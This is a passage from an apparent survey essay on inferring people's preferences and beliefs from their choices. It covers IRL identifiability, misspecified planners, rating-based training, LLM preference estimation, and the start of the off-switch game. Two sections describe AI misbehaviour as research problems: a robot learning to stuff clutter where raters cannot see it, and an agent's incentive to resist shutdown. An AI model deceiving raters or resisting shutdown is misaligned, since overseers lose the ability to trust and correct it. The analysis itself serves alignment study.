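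Sometimes observing a second kind of real choice is enough to resolve the ambiguity. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, model a physician who first decides which treatments to make available, then reads a diagnostic report and picks one. She expects to be blamed in hindsight in proportion to how far her choice fell short of the best treatment on her list. In their example, adding an experimental treatment raises the expected benefit to the patient from 6 units to 6.5, but it also raises the standard she will be judged against in hindsight. If she expects more than a third of a unit of blame for each unit of shortfall, she leaves the treatment off the list.

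In general, her preferences among lists don't separate how much she minds blame from how informative she expects the report to be. Her later choices of treatment reveal how informative the report is, because in this model blame affects only the list, so the two kinds of data together identify both quantities. This shows how choices made at a different stage can separate a person's information from what they care about, though it is a theorem about a model and not a finding about physicians.

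### Counting the unknowns in a sequence of choices

A driver's choices are more complicated than bets, because each turn affects which choices come next. Consider the smallest interesting case, with two states and two actions. The policy contains two free numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. The explanation contains nine:

- one discount factor, $\gamma$
- four rewards, one for each combination of state and action
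- four transition probabilities, since the chance of landing in the second state is whatever the first leaves over

(Rawat and Rust give a general formula that comes to 11 here. It fixes one reward per state in advance, and it counts both transition probabilities for each combination even though they add up to one.)

Suppose the observer knows the discount factor, estimates the dynamics from visible transitions, and assumes rational expectations. With two states and two actions, the observer must still infer four unknown rewards from only two numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that with more states and actions, the observer is always short by one number per state.

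The missing number is the value of being in the state. Under softmax choice with $\beta=1$, which the rest of this section uses,

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

A driver who turns left 73 percent of the time values left one unit more than right, but left and right could be worth 9 and 8 or −1 and −2.

Softmax choice can describe rational people. In the economists' reading, the driver always makes the best choice, and the choices look random only because the observer misses some passing considerations. Those considerations even help the observer, because how often the driver goes left shows how much better left is. A driver who went left every time would reveal only that left was at least as good. If every reward were equal, any behavior would be optimal, as Cao and colleagues note.

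### The drive or the picnic

We can write down all the reward functions that fit the same policy. Choose any number $h(s)$ for each state and define

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s)$$

The extra terms work like a chain of loans. With each move, the driver receives a loan of $\gamma h(s')$ for the state that comes next, and repays it with the following move. On a trip through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, the extra terms add up to

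$$-h(s_0)+\gamma h(s_1)-\gamma h(s_1)+\gamma^2h(s_2)-\gamma^2h(s_2)+\dots=-h(s_0)$$

The total depends only on where the driver starts. The new reward function therefore lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $h(s)$, so the driver's policy stays the same. Cao and colleagues prove that no other reward functions fit. For each way of assigning values to states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy.

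Suppose the left road always leads along the river to a picnic spot, after which the driver goes home and nothing else of value happens. The right road is worth 8 units in total, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The driver may value the drive at nothing and lunch at the picnic spot at 10, which makes the left road worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. Or the driver may value the drive itself at 9 and lunch at nothing. Setting $h=10$ at the picnic spot and zero everywhere else turns the first explanation into the second. Both predict that the driver goes left 73 percent of the time, so observing more trips can't distinguish them.

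One especially strange reward function in this set is the logarithm of the policy itself. Turning left then has a reward of −0.31 and turning right −1.31, and no state has any further value, so the driver cares only about the next turn. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation, but here it fits the behavior even though the observer has assumed a planner that looks ahead.

Every reward function in the set yields the same policy, so the ambiguity does not matter to an observer who only wants to copy the driver. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that it does matter if the observer wants to understand the driver's preferences.

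The set also depends on the dynamics, because $p$ appears in the formula. Suppose the picnic spot is now full half the time. The driver knows this, but finds out only on arrival whether there is room, and goes straight home if there isn't. If lunch was the attraction, the left road is now worth 4.5, and the driver will take it only 3 percent of the time. If the drive was the attraction, the left road is still worth 9, and the driver will take it as often as before. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car could fail in this way if its developers inferred rewards from city driving without separating them from the dynamics of city traffic, then sent the car into the countryside.

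Mistakes about the dynamics are worse than the ambiguity. Suppose the picnic spot has always been full half the time, but the observer's map shows that it always has room. The drive is worth nothing to the driver and lunch is worth 20, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9. The observer will consider every combination in which the value of the drive plus 0.9 times the value of lunch equals 9. This excludes the true combination, which gives 18. Only the right dynamics guarantee that the observer's set includes the truth, and if the truth is missing, watching more trips won't add it.

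### Finding the missing numbers

The observer needs one more number per state, and there are several places to get it.

**A known reward.** If the observer knows the true reward of one action in each state, along with the dynamics and the discount factor, the other rewards follow. Call the known action $a_s$. The formula for $\log\pi$ then gives

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_s)V(s')-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$$

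This gives one equation and one unknown per state, so the observer can solve for all the values and then work out the remaining rewards.

Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction that used this method. Readers can always quit, and the researchers assumed that quitting is worth zero, both at once and afterward. The equation then reduces to $V(s)=-\log\pi(\text{quit}\mid s)$. If 10 percent of readers quit at some point in the story, being at that point is worth 2.3 units. If another 10 percent of the remaining readers quit after the next episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then reading that episode is worth only 0.12 units in itself. Almost all of its appeal lies in the episodes that follow. (These figures are an illustration and don't come from the study.)

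Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that an observer can identify people's rewards from their behavior if the average reward in each state under some fixed policy is known, even if the reward of any single action is not. The average could come, for instance, from separate data in which researchers recorded rewards directly.

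But researchers often set a reward to zero because they have to set it to something. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show how this can go wrong in a model of firms entering and leaving a market. If an economist sets the fixed costs of staying in business to zero when they are actually positive, the estimated profits come out too high. To match how often firms enter and leave, the estimates of entry costs and of the proceeds from closing down must then be too high as well. The model still fits the data perfectly. But it exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs, because firms in the model can profit from repeatedly entering and leaving.

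Market prices sometimes reveal the value of a state directly. Kalouptsidi and colleagues examined a study of American farmland that assumed some costs of switching between crops and other uses were zero. They treated a field's resale price as a measure of what the field was worth to its owner in its current state. With this extra information, they tested the assumption and rejected it. The test relies on assumptions about the land market, but those are easier to check than an owner's private costs.

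If rewards depend only on the state, so that places have value but roads can't be enjoyable in themselves, then lunch must be worth 10. Rawat and Rust report a 2018 theorem showing that, under this assumption, the reward function can be recovered up to a constant if the outcome of each action is certain. In an experiment from the same work, researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an imitation method whose rewards depended on the original dynamics failed completely, while one trained with a method that separated rewards from dynamics learned to crawl. But people care about actions as well as places, and Rawat and Rust say that the theorem's conditions rarely hold in economic applications.

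**A second environment.** The observer can also watch the same person in a world that works differently. Suppose two reward functions both fit the person's behavior in both environments. Their difference must then have the form of a chain of loans under the first dynamics and also under the second. Cao and colleagues call the environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

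can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. (The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment.) They prove that in this case the two policies fix the reward function up to a constant, which has no effect on behavior. The result assumes that the same reward function applies in both environments and that the observer knows the dynamics and discount factor of each.

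When the picnic spot always had room, the drive plus 0.9 times lunch was worth 9. Once the spot is full half the time, the driver's choices reveal the value of the drive plus 0.45 times lunch. If the driver now goes left half the time, both roads must be worth 8. Lunch is then worth about 2.2 and the drive 7.

If the environments are too similar, small errors in the data become large errors in the estimated values. Suppose the spot had been full on only 5 percent of days. If the observer misjudged the new value of the left road by 0.1 units, the estimated value of lunch would be off by 2.2 units. If the spot were full half the time, the same mistake would throw the estimate off by a tenth as much. When the driver goes left about 73 percent of the time, misjudging that rate by two percentage points is enough to cause the 0.1-unit error.

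Cao and colleagues' theorem also covers two people who share a reward function but face different dynamics or discount the future differently. A patient driver with $\gamma=0.9$ and an impatient one with $\gamma=0.5$ give different weights to lunch but the same weight to the drive, so their choices can separate the reward for lunch from the reward for the drive. According to Rawat and Rust, later work shows that experts with different planning horizons can reveal their discount factors as well as their rewards. They also cite a proof that if the transition matrices of several environments are linearly independent, what the observer learns will transfer to new environments even if the reward function isn't fully known.

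All of this depends on the people having the same values. If one driver goes left more often than another, the first may be more patient or may like picnics more. An observer who assumes they differ only in patience is assuming they like picnics equally, which their driving can't confirm. Watching one person in two environments is safer, although that person's tastes can change between observations.

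No test of behavior, including these comparisons, can expose the reversed planner. Irrationality is therefore the harder part of the problem, though not all of it. If the observer can rely on softmax choice, an experiment such as changing the odds of finding room at the picnic spot gives a definite answer.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

The observer may not need to remove the ambiguity. A prediction is safe if every reward function that fits the data leads to it. The two explanations of the driver's behavior give the following chances of a left turn.

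| Change | Only lunch matters | Only the drive matters |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73% | 73% |
| a toll on the left road that costs the driver 1 unit | 50% | 50% |
| the picnic spot is full half the time | 3% | 73% |
| the driver enjoys lunch half as much | 3% | 73% |

Kalouptsidi and colleagues examine a very wide range of changes and work out which ones allow safe predictions. Predictions are safe when a fixed amount is added to a payoff, as with the toll, provided the observer knows the amount in the person's own units. They are also safe when an option is removed, with some extra conditions if states disappear along with it. They are generally unsafe when the dynamics change, and under nearly every other change to payoffs, including cutting a cost by a percentage or giving one group the preferences of another. Some of these unsafe predictions become safe if the observer correctly assumes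 that the reward function has a particular mathematical form.

In the farmland study, one version of the model kept the assumption that some switching costs were zero, and another used resale prices instead. Both predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in what crops earn. But they predicted effects in opposite directions for a higher cost of replanting crops, which is similar to a tax on fertilizer. A researcher with only the first version couldn't have told from its fit which of its predictions to trust.

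Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that a safe prediction of behavior is necessary, but not sufficient, for safely judging whether a change makes people better off. However, van der Laan and colleagues show that policies can be safely compared if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The difference in value between any two policies is then the same for every reward function that fits, because switching between these functions raises or lowers the value of all policies by the same amount.

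For example, ignoring the passing considerations that the observer misses, the driver's current policy is worth 0.73 × 9 + 0.27 × 8 = 8.73 per trip, and always turning right is worth 8. The observer can conclude that having to turn right would leave the driver 0.73 units worse off per trip, without knowing whether the driver is attracted by the drive or the picnic.

An artificial agent that helps people by driving them on existing roads can compare routes correctly without knowing why people like them. An agent that plans new roads needs to know why, because new roads change the dynamics, and different explanations of past behavior would then lead it to choose different roads. Even on existing roads, the comparisons aren't guaranteed to be correct if the agent has the dynamics wrong or if people's choices aren't close to softmax.

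### Someone who is unsure of her own values

So far, we have assumed that the person knows what they want. But a rational person can also be uncertain about their own values, and their behavior may not show that uncertainty.

Suppose Alice and Bob (not the poker players) are choosing between a meat dish and a vegetarian one. Both enjoy meat more, by 5 units. Alice thinks there is a 60 percent chance that animal suffering matters, in which case the meat dish does 10 units of harm, and a 40 percent chance that it doesn't matter, so her expected harm is 6 units. Bob has no such doubts and counts the harm as 6 units. For both of them, the meat dish is 1 unit worse overall, so they order the vegetarian one. They will also agree about every other choice, as long as Alice learns nothing new about whether animal suffering matters.

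Suppose an agent finds a conclusive argument that animal suffering doesn't matter. To help Alice, it should order meat, since she would want that if she knew what the agent knows, but to help Bob, it should order the vegetarian dish, because his concern for animals doesn't depend on whether such an argument exists. The agent needs to know which kind of person it is helping, and it can't tell from their dinner orders because they are identical.

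Alice and Bob would respond differently to new information, since the argument would change Alice's order but not Bob's. Alice also has a reason to look for such arguments. If she could find out the answer, she would have a 40 percent chance of learning that she can enjoy the meat dish with a clear conscience, which is worth 0.4 × 5, or 2 units. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2 units to find out, whereas Bob should give up nothing. An observer could tell them apart by seeing Alice read moral philosophy, or by offering both of them the argument and watching how they respond. A sufficiently capable observer might not need to see either, since other things Alice does may show how she would react.

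I find this reply convincing for cases in which somebody can supply the missing information.

It is weaker when nobody knows the answer, or when Alice has no way to look for it, because her uncertainty then doesn't affect what she does. Real people don't handle moral uncertainty as neatly as Alice, so their reactions to an argument are harder to interpret. If someone changes their order after hearing an argument, they may have learned something about what they valued all along, or the argument may have changed what they value.

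An agent that has only the record of past dinners can't do well for both Alice and Bob. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove a simple result that covers this case. Their setting is language models that use an archive of someone's diaries and messages to answer questions about what that person should do. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same distribution of archives, but the person's preferred action is $a_0$ in one and $a_1$ in the other. Any procedure that uses only the archive then has an error rate of at least one half in one of the two worlds.

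Archives of this kind look the same in both worlds, however long they are, so the procedure recommends $a_0$ with the same probability in each, and likewise $a_1$. These two probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at least one of them is no greater than one half. For example, an agent that ordered meat 70 percent of the time after finding the argument would be wrong 30 percent of the time if it were serving Alice and 70 percent if it were serving Bob.

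The proof holds even if everyone is rational, but only if the two worlds match perfectly. If the records they make likely differ even slightly, a long enough archive may be enough to tell them apart. Alpay and Alpay also list what can distinguish worlds that do match perfectly: a reliable statement of what the person prefers, an intervention such as showing Alice the argument, or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds in advance.

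Their example is someone deciding whether to join a church, not join, or postpone the decision. Two possible worlds contain the same messages and reported feelings but differ in a preference about commitment that the person hasn't yet expressed. In their scheme, the system should answer "unresolved". This differs from advising the person to postpone, because postponing is one of the three options and the archive doesn't show whether the person would prefer it.

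## Telling a mistaken belief from an unusual preference

Alice and Bob both chose rationally. When someone makes what looks like a bad choice, they may be wrong about the world, may be planning badly, or may want something an observer didn't expect.

Any of these could describe the driver with the picnic spot. The right road is worth 8 units, and the spot at the end of the left road is full half the time. The driver still goes left on 73 percent of trips, as if the left road were worth 9. With $\gamma$ still at 0.9, the following explanations all fit these choices.

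| Explanation | Chance of room, as the driver sees it | Value of lunch | What the left road is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| mistaken belief | 90% | 11.1 | 5 |
| unusual preference | 50% | 20 | 9 |
| faulty planning | 50%, but the driver forgets this at the fork | 10 | 4.5 |

The mistaken driver would be 3 units better off on the right road, so an assistant should mention the crowds. The forgetful driver needs a reminder at the fork. The driver who loves picnics needs no help, and an assistant that insisted on the right road would make this driver 1 unit worse off.

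An assistant that can talk to the driver can easily test for a mistaken belief by saying that the spot is full half the time. If the driver was mistaken and believes the assistant, left turns should fall to about 5 percent of trips. The test can't separate the picnic lover from the forgetful driver, who already knew about the crowds, because both will carry on as before. An assistant that learns only from records can't run this test.

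### When the observer already knows the goal

The usual strategy is to find situations in which either the belief or the preference is already known. In tennis, for example, the server almost certainly wants to win the point. Suppose a server wins 75 percent of points when the serve goes to the side the returner has left open, and 55 percent when it goes to the side the returner is covering. Serving wide is the better choice only if the returner is more likely to be covering the middle. A server who keeps serving wide presumably believes this, and an observer can compare that belief with what the returner does. If the returner covers the wide serve on 70 percent of points, serving wide wins 61 percent of points and serving down the middle wins 69 percent, so the belief is mistaken and a coach should correct it.

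If some servers enjoyed hitting wide serves, the same record would be much weaker evidence of what they believed. The observer also needs the right model of how servers plan, because a server may accept a worse chance on this point to keep the returner guessing on the next one.

Reddy and colleagues built a general method on this strategy. The observer can't find a person's internal model by counting what followed each action, because the counts describe what happened and not what the person expected. But if the person's reward function for task $i$ is known, the actions themselves are evidence about those expectations. Reddy and colleagues write the value of an action as

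$$Q_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

where $R_i$ is the known reward function and $T$ is the internal model, which takes the place of the real dynamics. The person follows softmax choice on these values. The program looks for the $T$ that makes the recorded actions most probable on all the tasks together. In practice, a neural network stands in for each $Q_i$, and the program adjusts the networks and $T$ at the same time, with a penalty for any $Q_i$ that breaks the equation.

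Inferring a person's beliefs from only one task can give an absurd answer. Suppose a player uses four arrow keys to reach the top right corner of a grid, and the keys don't do what the player thinks they do. The recorded key presses fit a model in which the player always expects any key to move them to the corner in one step, from any square, because a player who believed this would have no reason to regret any key press.

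Reddy and colleagues propose two cures. One is to record the same player on several tasks. If the player presses one key to reach the top right corner and another key, from the same square, to reach the bottom left, a single internal model has to make sense of both. The other cure is to allow only expectations that some real action would fulfill:

$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a'}p(s'\mid s,a')\,f(a'\mid s,a)$$

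Here $f$ is the probability that a player who pressed $a$ wanted the effect of $a'$. The player may confuse "left" with "down", but can't expect an effect that no action has, such as flying across the grid.

In simulations on a grid with 49 possible targets, the recovered internal models became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. Restricting the player's expectations helped when the keys were scrambled the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the scrambling changed from square to square. In another simulation, players believed the arrow keys set an object's speed, but the keys actually set its acceleration. The method correctly recovered this belief, including the assumption that inertia doesn't exist.

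### From beliefs back to values

Knowing a person's internal model can help an observer infer what the person wants on new tasks. Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated players whose keys were scrambled. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the players knew what the keys did, failed to learn their rewards. The researchers inferred the rewards accurately when they first recovered the internal model from tasks with known goals.

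Reddy and colleagues also tried learning rewards and the internal model at once, with a variant of the algorithm by Herman and colleagues. This did better than chance but much worse than learning them in turn. They connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem. Much of the difference presumably comes from the extra information in the tasks with known goals. Learning them in turn also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same from those tasks to the new ones.

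To find out whether real people have wrong internal models, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave the researchers nine tasks with known goals. Most players found the craft very hard to control and often crashed. The program compared 100 settings of the game's physics to find the one that would make the players' actions most sensible. Game speed mattered most, and the best fit was slower than the real game. The players acted as though they underestimated gravity.

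The researchers then used the fitted model to help the players. For each key press, the program worked out what it would have done in the slower game and carried out whichever real action came closest to that result. It didn't need to know where the player was trying to land. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, in varying order. With help, they landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not a statistically significant change.

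This is good evidence that the fitted model was useful, but weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs. The craft flew 30 percent slower with help, and a slower craft is easier to land for anyone with ordinary reflexes. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding. Either way, the player acts as if the game were slower. An assistant whose only goal is to land the craft can ignore the difference, but it matters to a teacher, because explaining the physics won't help a player who already understands it.

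### Assuming that the person knows the world

Often the observer has no tasks with known goals. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward function and the internal model together, but start from the assumption that the person probably knows how the world works. They choose both to make the average of

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\log\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$$

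over the record as high as possible. The first term rewards explanations that predict the person's actions. The second rewards internal models $\hat p$ that agree with what really happened, and $\lambda$ sets how much that agreement counts. At $\lambda=1$, the expression is the ordinary likelihood for a person whose internal model is the real dynamics.

Without the second term, an observer can't tell a truly high reward from what Wei and colleagues call falsely optimistic dynamics. In the picnic example, the driver may value lunch at 20 and expect room half the time, or value it at 11.1 and expect room 90 percent of the time. Suppose the spot was full on five of ten recorded visits. At $\lambda=1$, the second term makes the accurate belief about 165 times as probable as the optimistic one, before the observer considers the driver's choices. At $\lambda=0.1$, the ratio is only 1.7, and at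 $\lambda=0.001$, practically 1.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect on a five-by-five grid, where a simulated expert walks between opposite corners and can't move diagonally. For each setting of $\lambda$, they converted the inferred rewards into shares that add up to 1 across the grid. The goal square's true share was 1, but the program gave it 0.21 at $\lambda=0.001$, 0.43 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.41 at $\lambda=10$. At the lowest setting, the inferred internal model also contained many impossible diagonal moves, mostly toward the goal, so the program partly attributed the expert's progress to a mistaken belief in shortcuts.

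A method that first estimated the dynamics and then held them fixed gave the goal 0.36. It produced impossible moves too, but in no particular direction. The joint method has an advantage in places the expert never went. With a high $\lambda$, it fits the recorded outcomes closely and predicts that unrecorded detours turn out badly, much as one might assume that hikers avoid a forest for a reason. On a standard set of simulated robots, the two versions of the method outperformed the others in six of nine settings.

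The experts in these tests did know their surroundings. A driver who is wrong about the crowds breaks the assumption, and with a high $\lambda$ the observer then misreads the mistake as a strong liking for picnics. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how well-informed people are, which the observer has to learn from another source. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

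### What a wrong assumption costs

Even an observer who gets the beliefs right can go wrong about the planner. Suppose someone has ten days to claim a refund worth 50 units. Filling in the form takes 1 unit of effort on any day, and each day of delay loses a tiny amount. A rational person who wants the refund will claim it on the first day. But suppose that today's effort always feels twice as large as tomorrow's. Waiting then looks better every morning, until the tenth day, when there is no tomorrow left and the person finally fills in the form. (Economists have explained procrastination in roughly this way, as Reddy and colleagues mention.)

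An observer who assumes softmax choice will become steadily more confident that this person doesn't want the refund. By the ninth day, an assistant that trusted the observer might throw the form away. When the person claims the refund after all, the observer may decide that the person acts largely at random, which is also wrong.

An observer can predict behavior well and still make this mistake. If a student practices scales every day for a year to pass one audition, the explanation that the student loves scales correctly predicts 364 days out of 365. The audition is the real reason, but an explanation based on it will predict less accurately if the observer misjudges the student's schedule and gets even a few days wrong.

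*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred values are wrong too, given unlimited data. The answer depends on what the observer wants to know. An observer who only wants to learn which policies are best for the person can assume softmax choice, even if the person chooses quite differently, as long as in every state the person sometimes takes each action and takes the best one most often. Someone who forgets on most Fridays that the bridge is closed doesn't meet this condition.

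Learning how the person ranks all policies, including the inferior ones, is much harder. To do this, an observer who assumes softmax choice can be wrong only about the value of $\beta$, because that error just stretches or shrinks all the rewards by the same factor. (At the fork, $\beta$ mattered more because the observer had seen only one turn and was also trying to learn about the road.) Suppose a driver takes the best of three roads 60 percent of the time but, out of habit, takes the worst more often than the second-best. The observer will correctly identify the best road but, if that road closes, will recommend the worst one instead of the second-best.

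An observer who assumes perfectly optimal choice is worse off than one who assumes softmax choice. Even if the assumption is true, there is no guarantee about the full ranking of policies, and any departure from it removes the guarantee about the best ones.

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor, either. In their later work, Skalse and Abate measured the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that it is almost unrelated to the true one. If the observer's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. Yet published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

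The picnic example shows where this result comes from. Suppose the spot always has room and the driver's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.89. The observer will accept any combination in which the value of the drive plus 0.89 times the value of lunch equals 9. In one such combination, lunch is worth −1,000 to the driver and the drive is worth 899. At the true discount factor, these values make the left road worth −1, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the driver prefers the right road.

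Nobody values lunch that way. If the observer considers only values between 0 and 20 for lunch, the error in the value of the left road is at most 0.2. Such a restriction can sometimes restore a guarantee, as it can with errors about the dynamics, but Skalse and Abate warn that the true reward function must be among those that remain. I take the theorems to show how much a guarantee depends on such restrictions, not that every small error will be disastrous.

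A similar result concerns small errors in the observed behavior. For softmax choice and any other model in which behavior changes smoothly with rewards, two reward functions can be almost as far apart as the scale allows and still lead to nearly the same policy. This happens, for example, when someone is almost indifferent. A driver who prefers left by 0.01 units goes left 50.25 percent of the time, and one who prefers right by the same amount goes left 49.75 percent of the time. The scale treats these preferences as opposites because it ignores their strength. An assistant that confused the two drivers would do very little harm unless it treated the tiny preference as important.

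### Adding biases by hand, or learning them

One remedy is to build known biases into the planner. If the observer considers that today's effort may feel larger than tomorrow's, nine days of delay no longer show that the person doesn't want the refund. Skalse and Abate cite work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman as an example of adding such detail by hand. But it is hard to know which biases to add. An observer who accounts for procrastination but not forgetfulness will read a forgotten form as a sign of procrastination or indifference.

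The other remedy is to learn the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan with pioneering this approach in 2019. A learned planner can include biases that nobody has named, but the impossibility theorem still applies, so the learner needs information besides behavior. Tasks with known goals can provide it, as they did for the Lunar Lander players. If an observer knows that a group of people wanted their refunds, the dates on their forms show how they procrastinate. The observer can then use this pattern to interpret people whose wishes are unknown, assuming that both groups procrastinate in the same way.

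Neither remedy will produce a perfect model of human choice, so Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred reward functions carefully, combining behavior with other data, and designing agents that allow for the possibility that their reward function is wrong.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Developers also train AI systems on people's ratings of what the systems have done. A rating depends on what the person believes happened as well as what they value.

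Suppose a robot tidies a room and the owner rates the result from a photograph. A tidy room is worth 10 units to the owner, and clutter stuffed into the wardrobe takes away 6. The wardrobe is closed in the photograph, and the owner thinks there is a 10 percent chance it is full of clutter, so the rating is 10 − 0.1 × 6, or 9.4. A second robot leaves a few things on the floor, with the wardrobe open and empty, and the owner rates the result 7.

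If the wardrobe in the first photograph is full, that room is worth only 4 to the owner. But a program that assumes the owner knows about the clutter will conclude that the clutter reduces the room's value by only 0.6. It has mistaken the owner's false belief for an unusual tolerance of clutter, and a robot trained on its conclusions will learn to fill the wardrobe with clutter.

More ratings of the same kind won't correct this. The program could recover the true figure of 6 by dividing 0.6 by the owner's 10 percent suspicion, but only if it knew how suspicious the owner was. If it guessed 20 percent, it would arrive at 3 and judge the two rooms equally good. Where possible, opening the wardrobe before the owner rates the room is much more reliable. For long or technical work, people may not be able to inspect everything, and then the program needs a model of what they noticed and what they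 assumed about the rest.

### How much a realistic amount of data can show

Even when beliefs and values can be separated in theory, doing so may take far more data than anyone has. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated people who choose among options with uncertain outcomes by softmax on expected utility. He then used a statistical program to estimate their beliefs, their utilities and how closely their choices followed expected utility ($\beta$). The program estimated $\beta$ precisely, but beliefs and utilities remained almost as uncertain as before, because a change in one could make up for a change in the other.

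Helzner then added choices with stated odds, such as a lottery with a known chance of winning. Like the coin-flip bets on the weather, these choices reveal utilities separately from beliefs, given unlimited data. With a realistic number of choices, though, they narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1 percent, compared with the same number of ordinary choices. An observer can therefore measure how consistently someone chooses without learning much about why. Other lotteries might be more informative, but Helzner leaves the search for them to future work.

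### Preferences and errors in language models

Researchers can collect far more choices from a language model than any person would agree to make. They can also instruct a model to have particular priorities and then check whether those priorities show up in its behavior. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

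Each model played games against a scripted partner. In a public goods game, players decided how many of ten tokens to contribute to a shared benefit. In a collective-risk game, they risked losing their savings if they contributed too little. In a resource game, they drew on a common stock that could collapse. Choices also affected an environment, which players saw as a number. Each game had 500 scenarios of one to five rounds, and each model played 100 of them ten times to show how much its choices varied.

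The researchers described a player's preferences by the weights it gave to money, equality and the environment, and by how it divided the weight on money between itself and its partner. The probability of choosing action $a$ was

$$P(a\mid s)=(1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a\mid s)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a\mid s)\big]+\frac{\epsilon}{n}$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ comes from planning to the end of the game, $p_{\text{one}}$ comes from looking only one step ahead, and $\omega$ is how often the player looks only one step ahead. With probability $\epsilon$, the player picks one of the $n$ actions at random. Three more parameters in the two planners measure how closely choices follow value, how much the player discounts the future, and how strongly it tends to repeat its last action.

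An example shows why the preferences and the errors need to be separated. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.4 to the player and 0.8 to the partner. In a single round, contributing makes sense only for a player who puts more than 43 percent of the weight on the partner's money. But if the partner copies the player's last move, a token contributed now also returns 0.8 to the player in the next round. A completely selfish player should contribute too, provided it discounts the next round by less than a quarter. A generous player and a farsighted selfish one look the same until the last round, when only the generous one keeps contributing. Abels and colleagues varied the partner's rule and the length of the game, which creates many contrasts of this kind.

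They compared the games with 15 questionnaire-style tests, most of them developed for people. With no instructions about priorities, all three models gave their own money and others' money about equal weight in the tests, but gave others' money almost no weight in the games. They also put much less weight on the environment in the games than in the tests. Models fitted to the test answers predicted that players would earn less for themselves than they did, even in the final round. Poor planning can't explain the gap in the final round, because there are no later rounds to plan for.

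The researchers also gave the language models 24 sets of instructions, such as to care only about the environment. For the 23 that defined a clear target, the estimated weights followed the intended ones fairly closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across the games. Smaller differences between intended weights partly disappeared in the estimates. Players told to give money a weight of one third had an average estimate of 0.47, and those told to give it one half had 0.48.

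Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than taking the instructed preferences as given and estimating only the errors. It also did better than assuming almost perfect planning and estimating only the preferences. When applied to other games, the fitted models usually predicted choices at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the instructed preferences.

Better prediction doesn't prove that the split between preferences and errors is right, and Abels and colleagues say that estimating the two together does not rule out other splits. Their starting assumptions favor explanations with few errors, so the method may count a model's systematic mistakes as preferences when the data could support either. They also told each player exactly what rule its partner would follow, which removed most of the uncertainty about beliefs. They warn that with unknown partners,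 a player's wrong expectations could end up in its estimated preferences.

For players instructed to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on it was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the resource game. The low estimate has several possible explanations. The instruction may have had less influence in the resource game, or the players may have misjudged how the stock would recover, an error that the model has no term for. Restraint in that game can also earn players money, so it is weak evidence of concern for the environment. A developer who wanted to fix the behavior would need to know which explanation was correct, because rewriting the instruction would do little for a player that already cared about the stock but misjudged its recovery.

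## Whether learning the world reduces an agent's reasons to defer

An agent that has misread what people want will do less harm if they can stop it. The agent may have a reason to prevent that, however, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed removing this reason by making the agent unsure of what people want. If it is trying to help someone who knows better than it does what would help, it should let that person decide whether to switch it off. But as the agent learns about the world, it may need to ask people less and less.

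### The off-switch game

The game has one robot and one person. The robot has a plan that would be worth $U$ to the person, who knows $U$. The robot doesn't know $U$, but it wants the person to get as much value as possible. It has three choices:

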